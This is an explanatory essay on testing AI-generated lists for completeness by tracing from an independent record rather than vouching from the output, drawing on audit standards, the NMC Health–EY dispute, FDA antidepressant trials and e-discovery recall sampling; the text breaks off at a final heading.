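# Testing AI outputs for completeness against an independently defined population

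## Why can't checking what an AI output contains show what it left out?

A completeness test checks whether a list, a summary or a set of search results contains everything it should. Financial auditors run such tests on company accounts, lawyers on the documents they hand over in a lawsuit, and statisticians on a census. The same problem now comes up when someone asks an AI system to search a large body of material for, say, every contract with a certain clause or every patient record that mentions a side effect. People mostly do this because they can't read all the material themselves, so they check only the output, which is short enough to read. Anything the AI system left out is in the material they didn't read.

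Suppose a regulator holds 100,000 consumer complaints about cars and asks an AI system to list every one that reports brake failure. The system returns 4,000. An official draws 200 of the 4,000 at random and reads the original complaints. In 180 of them, the driver does report brake failure. The other 20 are about something else, such as a squeal or a warning light. This is a good check, and probably the one most offices would run.

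### What the official learns from 200 complaints

The 100,000 complaints are the *source*, the material from which the AI system made its output. The *system under audit* is the AI system and any search and indexing tools it used. The *population* is everything a complete output would contain, which here means every complaint among the 100,000 that reports brake failure. It excludes brake failures that no driver complained about, and someone has to decide beforehand whether a soft pedal counts. An *omission* is a complaint that belongs to the population but is missing from the output. Nobody knows how big the population is, because a regulator that had already identified those complaints would not have needed the AI system.

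*Precision* is the number of correct entries in the output divided by the size of the output. *Recall* is the same number divided by the size of the population.

The official's sample gives a good estimate of precision. Since 180 of 200 entries were correct, precision is about 90 percent, with a margin of roughly four percentage points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence. About 3,600 of the 4,000 entries are therefore right. To get recall, the official would have to divide 3,600 by the size of the population, which is 3,600 plus the number of omissions. If *m* stands for the omissions, then

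recall = 3,600 / (3,600 + *m*)

and nothing in the sample bears on *m*. The rows below are invented, but the official could be living in any of them.

| Omissions (*m*) | Population | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 90% | 100% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 3,600 | 7,200 | 90% | 50% |
| 32,400 | 36,000 | 90% | 10% |

In every row the official draws from the same 4,000 entries and finds the same 180 correct, so the sample can't distinguish between the rows. In the second row the two percentages happen to coincide, which makes it easy to confuse "90 percent of the list is right" with "90 percent of the cases are on the list". The only limit on *m* comes from counting the source. Since 96,000 complaints are not on the list, at most 96,000 are missing, and recall lies between about 3.6 and 100 percent.

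Reading more of the list hardly narrows that range, because an omitted complaint can never enter the sample. Each listed complaint has a 1 in 20 chance of being included in a sample of 200, and a 1 in 2 chance if the official reads 2,000 entries. If the official reads all 4,000, the regulator knows the list's precision exactly but has learned nothing more about the omissions.

High precision is at best indirect evidence of completeness, because one would expect a clean sample from a very good system and also from one that picked up only the easy complaints. It may be reasonable to guess that a system that gets nine entries in ten right is probably competent, and that a competent system probably finds most of what is there, but that guess rests on experience with other systems and other lists, and it can easily be wrong. For example, a system that lists only complaints containing the words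 "brake failure" will have very high precision, but it will miss the driver who wrote that the pedal went to the floor and the car kept going. Leaving out doubtful cases tends to raise precision and lower recall.

Auditors call the two directions of checking *vouching* and *tracing*. Vouching starts from the output and goes back to the source. The official picks a listed complaint, opens the original and sees whether it reports brake failure. This finds false or wrong entries. Tracing starts from the source and goes forward to the output. The official picks one of the 100,000 complaints, reads it and, if it reports brake failure, looks for it on the list. If it isn't there, the official has found an omission. Both procedures involve much the same reading, but vouching picks complaints from the list, while tracing picks them from the full 100,000.

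Tracing is also duller work. If one complaint in 25 is about brake failure, the official has to read about 25 complaints to find one that can test the list for omissions, whereas in vouching every complaint the official opens helps check an entry on the list. That probably partly explains why people try vouching first.

### The rule in financial auditing

Auditors have long dealt with this problem because companies have reasons to leave things out. A firm can keep debts off its books to look solvent, or leave out sales to pay less tax. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, defines the two relevant claims in the wording of the international standard ISA 315. *Occurrence* is the claim that the transactions in the books happened and belong to the company. *Completeness* is the claim that everything that should be in the books is in them. Auditors test for occurrence by vouching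 and for completeness by tracing.

The plainest statement of the rule is in paragraph .17 of the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. If items are missing from an account, an auditor cannot discover this "by sampling the recorded items". The auditor has to draw the sample "from a source in which the omitted items are included". The standard dates from 1983, and the reasoning has nothing to do with computers. (Auditors use "population" a little differently, for the pool from which they draw a sample. Under paragraph .24 every item in that pool should have an opportunity to be selected. The official's pool was the list of 4,000, and there the requirement was met. It was the wrong pool for finding omissions.)

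The board gives two examples. One concerns accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. Suppose a company takes delivery of goods in December and leaves the bill out of its year-end accounts. An auditor can stare at the recorded bills for as long as he likes and every one of them may be genuine. But the supplier wants its money, and in January or February the company pays. So the auditor samples the cash payments made after the year end, asks what each one was for, and where the answer is goods delivered before the year end, looks for the debt in the December accounts. (A bill that the company still hasn't paid when the auditor looks will escape this test.)

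The other example concerns sales. When goods leave a warehouse, someone fills in a shipping document, whether or not the accounts department later records a sale. An auditor who suspects that sales are missing can sample shipping documents and look for the matching entries in the books. In both cases the auditor starts from a record that was made for another purpose, such as paying a supplier or moving goods, and that still exists when the accounts omit the transaction. For the regulator, the nearest equivalent is the file of complaints as they arrived.

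Under paragraph .26, the auditor projects the errors in a sample to the items from which the sample came. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. The official at the regulator also read one entry in 20, so the 20 wrong entries project to about 400 across the list. That projection covers the 4,000 entries on the list and has no bearing on the other 96,000.

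The PCAOB divides an auditor's uncertainty into two kinds, and a larger sample can reduce only one of them. Sampling risk is the possibility that a sample differs from the pool it came from, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk is everything else, including the choice of a procedure that can't detect the problem, so an auditor can examine every item and still miss it. The example in paragraph .11 is the confirmation of receivables, the sums that customers owe a company. The auditor writes to the customers in the company's records and asks whether they agree with the balance, but a customer who isn't in the records gets no letter, so the procedure can't reveal the omission. The four-point margin of error on the brake-failure list measures only sampling risk, so it doesn't show how complete the list is.

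The PCAOB's *Quality Control Standard (QC 1000)* (2024), a package of rules on how audit firms supervise their own work, changes paragraph .11 from 15 December 2026. The change does not matter here, because the receivables example stays word for word the same. Only the end of the paragraph differs, where the board drops a reference to an older standard that it is rescinding. The board has since amended the quality-control rules, but Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026) confirms that the effective date has not changed.

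*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether the auditor designed the test to look for understatement or overstatement. The quality of evidence consists of its relevance and its reliability, and an auditor cannot make up for poor quality by collecting more of the same type. Two hundred vouched complaints are therefore good evidence about false entries but irrelevant to omissions, and vouching two thousand would not change that.

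Even trained auditors have trouble testing for completeness. ACCA reviews the work of audit firms, and in a quarterly update of December 2023 its reviewers described completeness as a common issue that they had raised before and that remained significant. Some auditors had tested sales with samples from the ledger, when they should have started from sales orders or till rolls. Others had matched recorded debts to invoices, which tests whether the debts are valid, but had not checked later payments and invoices for unrecorded debts. Some had also treated an item as low risk because the recorded amount was small, but a small amount is a reason for more concern when the risk is that most of it is missing. Some remedies are simple. Where a bank has not supplied a letter setting out the client's accounts, the reviewers suggest watching the client log in to online banking, in case it shows an account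 the auditor didn't know about.

### Asking whether the list is complete

The regulator could ask the AI system whether the 4,000 complaints are all there are, and the system may well answer yes. Auditors face a similar situation, since a company's managers routinely state in a signed letter that the accounts are complete.

The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, an interpretation that dates from April 1986 and is older than the board itself, addressed how far an auditor could rely on management's written assurance. It distinguished completeness from the other four kinds of claim in a set of accounts because the auditor has to consider what someone has improperly excluded, rather than what is in the accounts. Management's assurance was not sufficient evidence of completeness, even when combined with an assessment of control risk, meaning the risk that the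 company's own procedures would fail to prevent or catch an error. It could accompany other procedures but not replace them. Where serious omissions were plausible, the auditor had to run tests aimed at finding them, such as tests of related records or comparisons of the figures with what one would expect.

The PCAOB deleted the interpretation for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, so it is no longer a current requirement, though paragraph .17 of the sampling standard still stands. The interpretation's argument still applies fairly well to the brake-failure list. The AI system's assurance takes the place of the managers' letter, and the regulator's confidence in the system's workings, perhaps because it did well on an earlier batch, takes the place of the assessment of control risk. Neither involves looking at any complaint outside the list. The AI system's assurance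 may be even weaker evidence than the managers', because a manager who hid a debt knows about it and might admit it under questioning, while an AI system cannot report a complaint it never retrieved.

The 1986 text does contain a concession for some kinds of income, such as the cash takings of a casino or of certain charities. According to the PCAOB text, an auditor of such income might struggle to reach an acceptable level of risk without relying on the organisation's own controls. This is presumably because a gambler who loses a banknote at a table leaves no record like a shipping document. Auditors rely on confidence in the process there because they have little other evidence. The regulator is better placed because it still has all 100,000 complaints.

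### Omissions that seem to show in the output

Checkers do catch some omissions by reading an output. If a list of invoices runs 1041, 1042, 1044, they can see that 1043 is missing. They may also notice that a total looks too low, or that a summary refers to five findings but lists only four.

But a reader can tell whether a gap in a list's numbering is suspicious only by knowing how the numbers came about. Invoice 1043 is missing only if somebody issued an invoice with that number and every invoice belongs on the list. Neither assumption helps with the brake-failure list. If the regulator numbers complaints as they arrive, a list of 4,000 out of 100,000 will consist mostly of gaps, and these are no cause for alarm because most complaints are about something else.

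Number sequences are weaker evidence of completeness than they look, even when every item belongs. A series that runs without a break from 1 to 4,000 looks the same whether the last number issued was 4,000 or 5,000. It also can't reveal a sale that was never invoiced. The ACCA reviewers listed, among other faults, the habit of testing sales by checking that invoice numbers run in order, which they said amounts to "confirming that the accounting system can count".

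Similarly, the list of 4,000 is 4 percent of the complaints, and the regulator can judge whether that is too low only by comparing it with another figure, such as last year's share or the number of brake repairs that dealers reported. Auditors call this kind of comparison an analytical procedure, and the 1986 interpretation counted it as proper evidence of completeness, but the evidence is rather coarse. If the regulator expects between 4 and 6 percent based on earlier years, a list of 4,000 will seem normal even if the true number is 6,000. A low total also doesn't show which complaints are missing. The comparison figure must also come from a source that is independent in practice as well as in name. The ACCA reviewers questioned auditors who relied on matching a company's sales to its VAT returns to confirm that its income was complete. A company usually fills in those returns from its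 own sales records, so a sale missing from one will tend to be missing from the other.

Even when the output itself contains a clue that something is missing, the official has to check the source to confirm it. Suppose one of the 4,000 complaints mentions an earlier letter, sent in March after the same car's brakes failed on the motorway, and no such letter is on the list. The official can suspect an omission by assuming only that the driver did write in March and that the letter arrived, but can test that assumption only by looking for the letter in the source. Most drivers also write only once, and this method catches only those omissions that some listed complaint happens to mention.

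Clues of this sort can prove that a list is incomplete, but their absence does very little to prove that it is complete. A list with no visible gaps may contain the whole population, or it may lack every complaint in which the driver described the failure without using the word "brake". To tell which, the official has to start from a record of the complaints, and that record must be one the AI system did not create, select or alter.

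## What makes a record independent of the system under audit?

An *independent record* is a record of the population that meets five conditions. Three are that the AI system did not create, select or alter it, and the other two concern when someone finalized the record and who reads it. Any one condition can fail while the other four hold, so a record that meets the first three can still mislead the regulator.

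*Origin* means that the system under audit did not create the record. If the official asks the AI system for every complaint that should be on its list, it will return much the same 4,000, and the official will calculate a recall of about 100 percent. Complaint numbers can have the same problem, but it is harder to spot. If the AI platform numbers each complaint as it loads the file, a handwritten letter that fails to load never gets a number, so there is no gap in the series to show that it is missing.

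*Selection* is independent when the system did not choose what went into the record. Suppose the official reads original complaints, but only the 10,000 that the platform's search tool ranked as most relevant. The letters are genuine and a human has judged every one, but the official may still miss the complaint from the driver whose pedal went to the floor, because the tool could have ranked it 60,000th.

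*Custody* means that the system cannot change the record afterwards. Some storage systems merge records they classify as duplicates. If two drivers copy the same template from a consumer website and change only the name and the car, a platform might keep one letter and discard the other. The file would then no longer be independent, although it was when it arrived.

*Timing* means that someone finalized the record before seeing the output. An official who reads the 4,000 entries before defining brake failure will tend to write a definition that fits the list. If the list includes no soft pedals, the official may well conclude that soft pedals never counted. This doesn't require dishonesty, and the official probably wouldn't notice it happening.

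A record is independent in its *reading* if whoever decides which items belong does not make the same mistakes as the system. If the regulator draws complaints at random from an untouched file but has the same AI system label them, the system will probably reject the sinking-pedal letter again.

Lawyers and auditors usually mean something else by independence: that a person has no loyalty or stake in the matter. Moulder (2025), in *NMC Health Plc (in administration) v Ernst & Young LLP*, gave less weight to one expert on foreign law because his firm had acted for the side that called him. The PCAOB's AS 1105 requires an auditor who relies on a company's specialist to assess whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgement. A second copy of the AI model has no stake in the first copy's reputation but is still useless as a reader here. A brake engineer from the car maker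 might be very good at recognising a failing brake from a vague letter, despite having an obvious stake.

### Independent records that lack the missing items

A record can meet all five conditions and still not contain what the official is looking for. For example, police officers write road accident reports without the regulator's AI system and keep them where it can't alter them. But a driver whose brake pedal sinks and who stops with the handbrake won't appear in those reports. That driver's complaint may be the mild, vaguely worded sort that the AI system misses.

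Suppose the population is 4,500 complaints. The list has 3,600 of them and lacks 900, so its true recall is 80 percent. The official has two outside records, one from garages and one from the police, and each covers 2,700 of the 4,500 cases. (The figures are invented.)

| | On the AI system's list | Missing from the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3,600 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Garage records | 2,160 | 540 | 2,700 |
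| Police reports | 2,610 | 90 | 2,700 |

Tested against the garage records, the list scores 2,160 out of 2,700, or 80 percent, which is correct. Tested against the police reports it scores 2,610 out of 2,700, or almost 97 percent. Both records cover 60 percent of the population. What the official needs, though, is

P(in the record | missing from the list)

which is 60 percent for the garages and 10 percent for the police. The police reports are still worth having, because each of those 90 cases is a proven omission. They just can't support the conclusion that the list is nearly complete. To guess at this probability without knowing the answer in advance, the official has to think about what kind of case each record would miss, and why.

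### Antidepressant trials at the FDA

Medical researchers have run this kind of completeness test on scientific journals. A drug company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials it plans to rely on, and file a plan for analysing each one before the results are in. It then sends the FDA the results, good or bad. For a long time, companies did not have to submit those results to a journal.

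Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the published literature, a procedure auditors call tracing.

Of the 74 trials, the FDA had judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and only 3 were published in line with the FDA's judgment. The published articles therefore presented 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) as positive, whereas the FDA had judged 38 of 74 (51 percent) positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Vouching might have exposed the 11 misdescribed trials, since a checker could have compared each article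 with its trial's data, but it could not have exposed the 23 unpublished ones.

In 2022 Turner and four colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials as negative, which is much better than the 3 out of 36 in the earlier comparison, though the numbers are small. The gap between the published and the FDA-based effect sizes had also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on the standardised scale such studies use.

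The FDA's file meets the condition of origin mostly because of timing and custody, even though the drug companies ran the trials and supplied the data behind both the file and the articles. A company had to file each trial before it knew the result, and could not withdraw it afterwards. The FDA's reviewers also interpreted the results themselves and held each trial to the analysis planned in advance. The file is weaker on coverage because it held trials meant to support an approval. A trial that a company ran for some other purpose could be missing from both the file and the journals, and Turner's comparison would not have revealed it.

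### What stood between EY and NMC's debts

NMC Health, a London-listed hospital group based in the United Arab Emirates, collapsed in 2020 after disclosing more than $4 billion of hidden debt. EY, one of the four biggest accounting firms, had audited its accounts for 2012 to 2018 and approved them without qualification. NMC's administrators, the insolvency specialists who took over the company, sued EY for about £2 billion. EY denied negligence, and the trial ran from May to October 2025. *NMC Health withdraws £2bn UK lawsuit against EY* (The National, 2026) reports that NMC withdrew the claim in January 2026, before the court could rule. EY admitted no liability. *NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026) reports that the administrators received £105.5 million.

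EY may have checked the company's debts against a list that the company itself had written, but no court has established who drew up the list, and it is also unclear from press accounts of the trial. More is known about how information reached EY, although much of that is allegation.

The best-established fact is that NMC kept two sets of accounting records and understated its debts by as much as $4 billion, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, records in *Primary Markets enforcement outcomes*. The administrators argued that the hidden loans were visible in the company's general ledgers, the full record of its transactions, according to Tahir (2025) in *Auditor EY sued for $2.6 billion in damages by UAE's NMC Health*. They said that NMC staff had discouraged EY from using the ledger system by saying it might crash, and that EY had accepted this for seven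 audit years. The International Accounting Bulletin also reported an allegation that EY could view some of the records only on a device that NMC staff controlled. The administrators also accused EY of misleading the accounting watchdog about how much access it had, which EY denied, according to City AM's *EY accused of missing ‘red flag’ in NMC collapse*.

When a client is uncooperative, auditors typically ask its banks. A bank's record of what it has lent meets the condition of origin very well. But Accountancy Age's *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over “extremely serious” audit failings at NMC Health* (2025) reports the administrators' allegation that EY failed to control its correspondence with NMC's banks, so that executives could manipulate the statements before EY used them. If so, the banks' records failed on custody. Even unaltered statements would have had a gap in selection, because an auditor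 can write only to the banks it knows about.

EY defended itself against the charge of negligence by arguing that everyone it could realistically have asked about NMC's finances was taking part in the deception. On both sides' accounts, then, the information had passed through people who were hiding the debt, so the lesson about custody holds regardless of who typed the list. The two sides disagreed over whether EY could and should have gone round those people.

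An independent record can reveal a discrepancy, but someone still has to find out which record is wrong. In 2019 EY feared that NMC's accounts had left out almost $272 million of loans and overdrafts from Bank of Baroda, according to the Financial Times' *EY warned NMC Health over bank account inconsistencies* (2020). The bank then said that the debt belonged to NMC's founder, and EY's review found that the bank had confused his accounts with the company's. That explanation could also be mistaken. The Financial Reporting Council, the accounting watchdog, wrote in a provisional report of a "very significant inconsistency" between NMC's reported debts and a creditor's statement. EY has contested that report, and City AM's *EY audit of NMC ‘was deficient in multiple respects’ says regulator* notes that the watchdog was still considering which of its complaints to maintain.

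### The PCAOB's rule on evidence that passes through the company

An official who opens the "original" complaints in the AI vendor's own viewer is in roughly the position of an auditor who reads a ledger on the client's laptop. Since 2024 the PCAOB has had a rule for such cases. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed to its auditor, such as bank statements, customers' orders or a carrier's shipping data. The auditor has to do two things:

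- understand where the information came from and what the company did with it before handing it over, including any changes it made
- test the information for changes and evaluate their effect, or else test the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

A company that keeps outside information can also modify it, according to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). An auditor can check for this by comparing the file with what the company originally received, or with a copy that comes directly from the outside source. Some changes, such as rewriting European dates in the American format, are harmless, but deleted entries and altered amounts are not, even if they were unintentional. One commenter on the draft pointed out that companies often move, process and change outside information until it is no longer really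 outside information. The same can happen to a complaints file that an AI platform has converted, split into passages and indexed.

The direction of the comparison matters here too. In the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), an auditor receives customer payment data that came from the bank through an automated feed and then through the company's software. The auditor picks some payments and looks for them on the bank statement, because the example's purpose is to test whether recorded sales happened. To find a payment that the company had deleted from the feed, the auditor would have to start from the bank statement.

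The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so audits of the 2026 calendar year are the first large group it covers. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents auditors of American public companies, asked for a year's delay, arguing that the paragraph was unclear and could be expensive. The PCAOB kept the date but softened enforcement. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets an auditor skip the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a "remote possibility" of a change that would make the information unreliable. As of November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project to alter the paragraph, though staff plan guidance on the use of AI by companies and auditors.

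The concession is reasonable when, as in the staff guidance, a company receives thousands of small invoices from unrelated suppliers and stores them as they arrive. It would be risky where an auditor judges the possibility remote mainly because of what the company's own people say about their process. At NMC, by EY's own account, those people were lying. Weak testing is also not rare. *PCAOB Wants Greater Auditor Scrutiny of Company-Produced Information* (2024) reports that 17 percent of the deficiencies in two years of inspections concerned insufficient testing of whether company data and similar information were accurate and complete.

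### Control totals, numbered series and append-only logs

Some simple devices make it harder for a record to lose items unnoticed. The oldest is probably the *control total*. Before anyone loads the complaints into the AI platform, a clerk in the mailroom counts each day's letters, adds up their complaint numbers, and keeps both figures away from the platform. After loading, the official asks a technician to calculate the same two figures from what the platform holds for each day, and compares them with the clerk's. If the mailroom has 412 letters for 14 May and the platform has 409, three are missing and the official knows to search that day's letters. The sum has no meaning except as a check, but it can catch errors that the count misses. If the platform drops one letter and loads another twice, the count is still 412, but the sum will almost certainly be off.

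A match shows that the letters reached the platform, but not whether the AI system then recognised the right ones as brake failures.

Numbered series work on the same principle, as long as someone other than the system under audit assigns the numbers. The clerk stamps a number on each envelope on arrival, keeps any spoiled ones, and each evening writes down the last number used. The official can then account for every number up to the last one recorded and will notice if the series stops short.

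Both devices rely on a clerk whose notebook nobody rewrites. Computer scientists reduce this reliance on the record's keeper with an *append-only log*, a record to which its operator can add entries but from which the operator cannot remove any without outsiders being able to notice. The best-known example protects websites. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has issued it a certificate. In 2011 an intruder at a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs in which such certificates would be visible.

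1. An authority submits a certificate to a log. The log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
2. The log computes a *hash* of each entry, a short string that changes if anyone alters the entry in any way. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single hash is left. This is the root, and it depends on every entry.
3. The log signs and publishes the root.
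4. Anyone who has kept an old root can check that the log has only grown. Say the old root covered four entries and the new one covers eight. The log supplies the combined hash of entries five to eight. The checker hashes this together with the old root, and the result must equal the new root. If someone has changed or removed any of the first four entries, it won't.
5. Website owners, or services that they pay, read through the log for certificates in their name that they never requested.

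A dishonest log operator could still show different roots to different people, so checkers need to compare the roots they have received. If the roots are consistent, checkers can be very confident that no entry has disappeared since it was added.

An auditor cannot tell from a certificate log whether it is complete, because a certificate authority can issue a certificate and never submit it. Chrome and Safari refuse certificates that come without a log's signed promise to include them, which makes an unlogged certificate much less useful to an attacker. The pressure to make an entry therefore comes from the browsers, which are outside the log. Some restaurants similarly promise a free meal to any customer who doesn't get a receipt, since a till can't record a sale that the cashier never rings up. A regulator that put complaints in an append-only log on arrival could prove years later that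 none had been removed, but the log would not include a letter that the mailroom threw away unopened.

### Does every list need another list to check it?

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston named the problem with letting a system supply its own test. He considered how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. A man could record each time he seemed to see something, such as a tree, and whether it was there. After enough correct entries, he would conclude that perception is usually right, but his only evidence that the tree was there is that he saw it.

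Alston pointed out that this argument isn't logically circular, because none of its premises states that perception is reliable. He called it epistemically circular, because one has to rely on perception to accept the premises. He also argued that such an argument can justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable, but that condition makes it useless to an auditor who doesn't yet know whether the source is reliable. A fortune-teller could check each crystal-ball reading by looking into the ball again, and she would get an equally good record. Similarly, the regulator learns nothing about an AI system's reliability when the system's list agrees with its own output about what should be on it.

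The regulator can avoid its circularity by reading some of the complaints directly. People may be unable to avoid it in perception, since they have no other access to trees.

A sceptic can reply that this only moves the problem to another record. Someone made the mailroom's file too, and the mailroom may have lost a sack of letters. One could check the file against the post office's delivery records, but someone made those as well. If a test required a list that had been proven complete, it could never begin.

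A record needs to be independent only of the failure that the test is meant to find. A mailroom loses letters because a sack falls behind a radiator, which has nothing to do with how a driver describes a brake pedal. The mailroom's file is therefore a good record for testing whether the AI system overlooks vaguely worded complaints, even if one letter in 200 is missing from it, but it is useless for testing whether the regulator received every complaint that drivers sent. The FDA's file meets this standard even though drug companies supplied its contents, because the failure in question was their choice of what to publish. NMC's general ledgers might have met it too. They were the company's own books, but according to the administrators they detailed the loans that the published accounts left out.

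This reply is probably right, but it requires the official to know which failure to test for, and a cause that nobody has thought of may have removed the same items from both records. It is also much weaker against deliberate concealment than against accidental loss, because a fraudster can find out which file the official relies on and alter that one as well.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the regulator's complaints sit on a cloud platform that also runs the AI system, and the platform exports a list of all the files it holds. The list's independence depends on which part of the platform wrote it. If the storage software wrote it as files arrived, the AI system played no part in creating it, and the list is a reasonable basis for finding complaints that the AI system overlooked. If the list comes from the search index, a scanned letter with no readable text may be missing from the index,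 the list and the AI system's output for the same reason. The official can test for this by uploading a few awkward files, such as a blank scan and a password-protected document, and checking whether they appear in the export. Neither kind of list will include letters that never reached the platform, so the official needs the mailroom's count to detect those.

A total that the AI system reports about its own work is not independent, because it comes from the system under audit. If the system reports that it reviewed all 100,000 complaints, the auditor still has to test that claim. A mismatch with an outside count can reveal a problem. For example, if the system reports 97,300 complaints and the mailroom counted 100,000, there is an error somewhere. Matching totals are much weaker evidence that the review was complete, particularly if someone told the system at the start how many complaints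 to expect.

A list made by another company's AI model is harder to judge. It is independent in origin, and also in selection if the second model worked from the raw letters rather than the first system's index. It may not be independent in reading, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The second list can still help find omissions. When it contains a complaint that the first list lacks, a person can read the letter to check whether it reports brake failure. But if the second model finds nothing new, that doesn't show the first list is complete, because both models may have missed the same letters.

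A list that an official compiles by hand with the help of AI search is the record most likely to mislead. The official may have read every letter on it with care and will defend it in good faith. But if the official found those letters with the platform's own search tool, the system under audit determined which letters the official read, so the selection isn't independent. A plain keyword search would remove that dependence but might not improve the list, since a search for "brake" would also miss a letter from a driver who wrote only about the pedal. The official would do better to take letters from the mailroom's file without searching.

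## How is the missing share measured when the whole source can be sampled?

Because the mailroom's file is an independent record of all 100,000 complaints, the official can estimate recall from a random sample of it. The official reads the sample, picks out the complaints that report brake failure, and checks what share of them are on the list.

Lawyers have worked out this procedure in unusual detail. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, and a large company may have millions to search. Law firms have used software to find them for more than a decade, and their opponents have wanted to know what the software missed.

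### Drawing and reading the sample

*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) adapts a protocol from a court order in an antitrust case about broiler chickens. The steps below largely follow the adapted protocol.

1. *Write down what belongs.* The official decides whether a soft pedal counts, and records the answer before anyone opens the AI system's list.
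2. *Freeze and count the source.* A technician makes a read-only copy of the mailroom's file and counts the complaints in it. Letters that arrive later stay out of the test, since otherwise the list would seem to lack complaints that the AI system never had.
3. *Draw the sample with ordinary code.* A short script picks 2,500 complaint numbers at random, giving every complaint the same chance. The official keeps the script and its seed, the starting number that fixes the draw, so that anyone can repeat it. Asking the AI system for 2,500 random complaints would let the system under audit choose its own test.
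4. *Label the sample blind.* People who know the subject read each complaint and decide whether it belongs. The letters come in random order, and the readers don't know which ones are on the list or how the AI system scored them.
5. *Trace forward.* The official takes each complaint that the readers accepted and looks for it on the list.
6. *Report recall with an interval.* The interval shows how far chance in the draw could have moved the estimate.

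Suppose the readers accept 140 of the 2,500 complaints, and 90 of the 140 are on the list. Estimated recall is 90 out of 140, or 64 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 72 percent.

The width of that interval depends mostly on the 140 letters that belong and very little on the 2,500 sampled. Lawyers often quote 385 as the sample size for a margin of five percentage points. But according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, estimating recall within that margin takes 385 documents that belong. At the regulator's rate of 5.6 percent, the official would have to read nearly 6,900 letters to find that many.

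Blind labelling matters even when the readers have no stake in the result. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments in which people's judgements of a document's relevance changed with what they knew about its origin, and even with the order in which they read the documents. A reader who knows that the AI system rejected every letter in a pile will expect to reject them too.

Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for Relativity, a company that sells AI review software, recommend a second pass that isn't blind. The readers look again at every document where they disagreed with the software, may change their answers, and log any changes. This will catch some mistakes, but it also shows the readers the software's answer when they are unsure of their own, so they will probably make some changes out of deference to it. The official can use the log to calculate recall before and after the second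 pass, and should probably report both figures.

Careful readers also disagree. In the studies that Grossman and Cormack review, a second competent team accepts no more than about 70 percent of the documents that a first team accepted. A very good list may therefore score only about 70 percent against an independent reader, and part of the regulator's missing 36 percent could be borderline letters. "Reports brake failure" is a narrower category than "relevant to this lawsuit", so readers should agree more often here. The official could check this by having a second team label the same sample. If that team accepts only 75 percent of what the first accepted, a list that scores 64 percent is 11 points behind the human readers. Grossman and Cormack propose this comparison as the more convincing test, though they knew of nobody who had used it.

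### A keyword filter in front of the AI system

Running an AI model over every document costs money, so many reviews start with a cheaper filter. Suppose the regulator first searched for "brake" and a few similar words, and gave the AI system only the 20,000 complaints that matched. The system listed 4,000 of these as reporting brake failure. It was right about 3,600 of them and missed 400 among the other 16,000. Of the 80,000 complaints that the filter discarded, 2 percent, or 1,600, also report brake failure.

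| | Complaints | Of which report brake failure |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Rejected by the AI system | 16,000 | 400 |
| Discarded by the filter | 80,000 | 1,600 |
| Whole source | 100,000 | 5,600 |

Among the complaints that passed the filter, recall is 3,600 out of 4,000, or 90 percent. *End-to-end recall* compares the list with the whole source, including material the AI system never received. It is 3,600 out of 5,600, or 64 percent. A vendor could quote the 90 percent in good faith, because it correctly describes how the AI system handled the complaints it received.

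The filter has a recall of its own. It let through 4,000 of the 5,600 complaints that belong, or 71 percent. (The list also has 4,000 entries, but that is a coincidence.) End-to-end recall is the product of the two:

(4,000 / 5,600) × (3,600 / 4,000) = 3,600 / 5,600

or 71 percent times 90 percent, which is 64 percent. The number of belonging complaints that pass the filter cancels out, so the rule holds whatever that number is. But the 90 percent has to come from complaints that passed this particular filter. A recall figure from the vendor's brochure, measured on somebody else's documents, would make the product a guess.

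Losses mount quickly along such a chain. Three steps with 90 percent recall each leave 73 percent. Keyword searches usually do much worse. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents of a lawsuit over a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20 percent. Of the documents they retrieved, 79 percent were relevant, so the results must have looked fine. In later trials organised by NIST, the American standards institute, the average recall of keyword searches was 57 percent in one year and below 25 percent in the next two. Grossman and Cormack advise against putting a keyword filter in front of the software unless there is no affordable alternative.

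### Why a low elusion rate proves little

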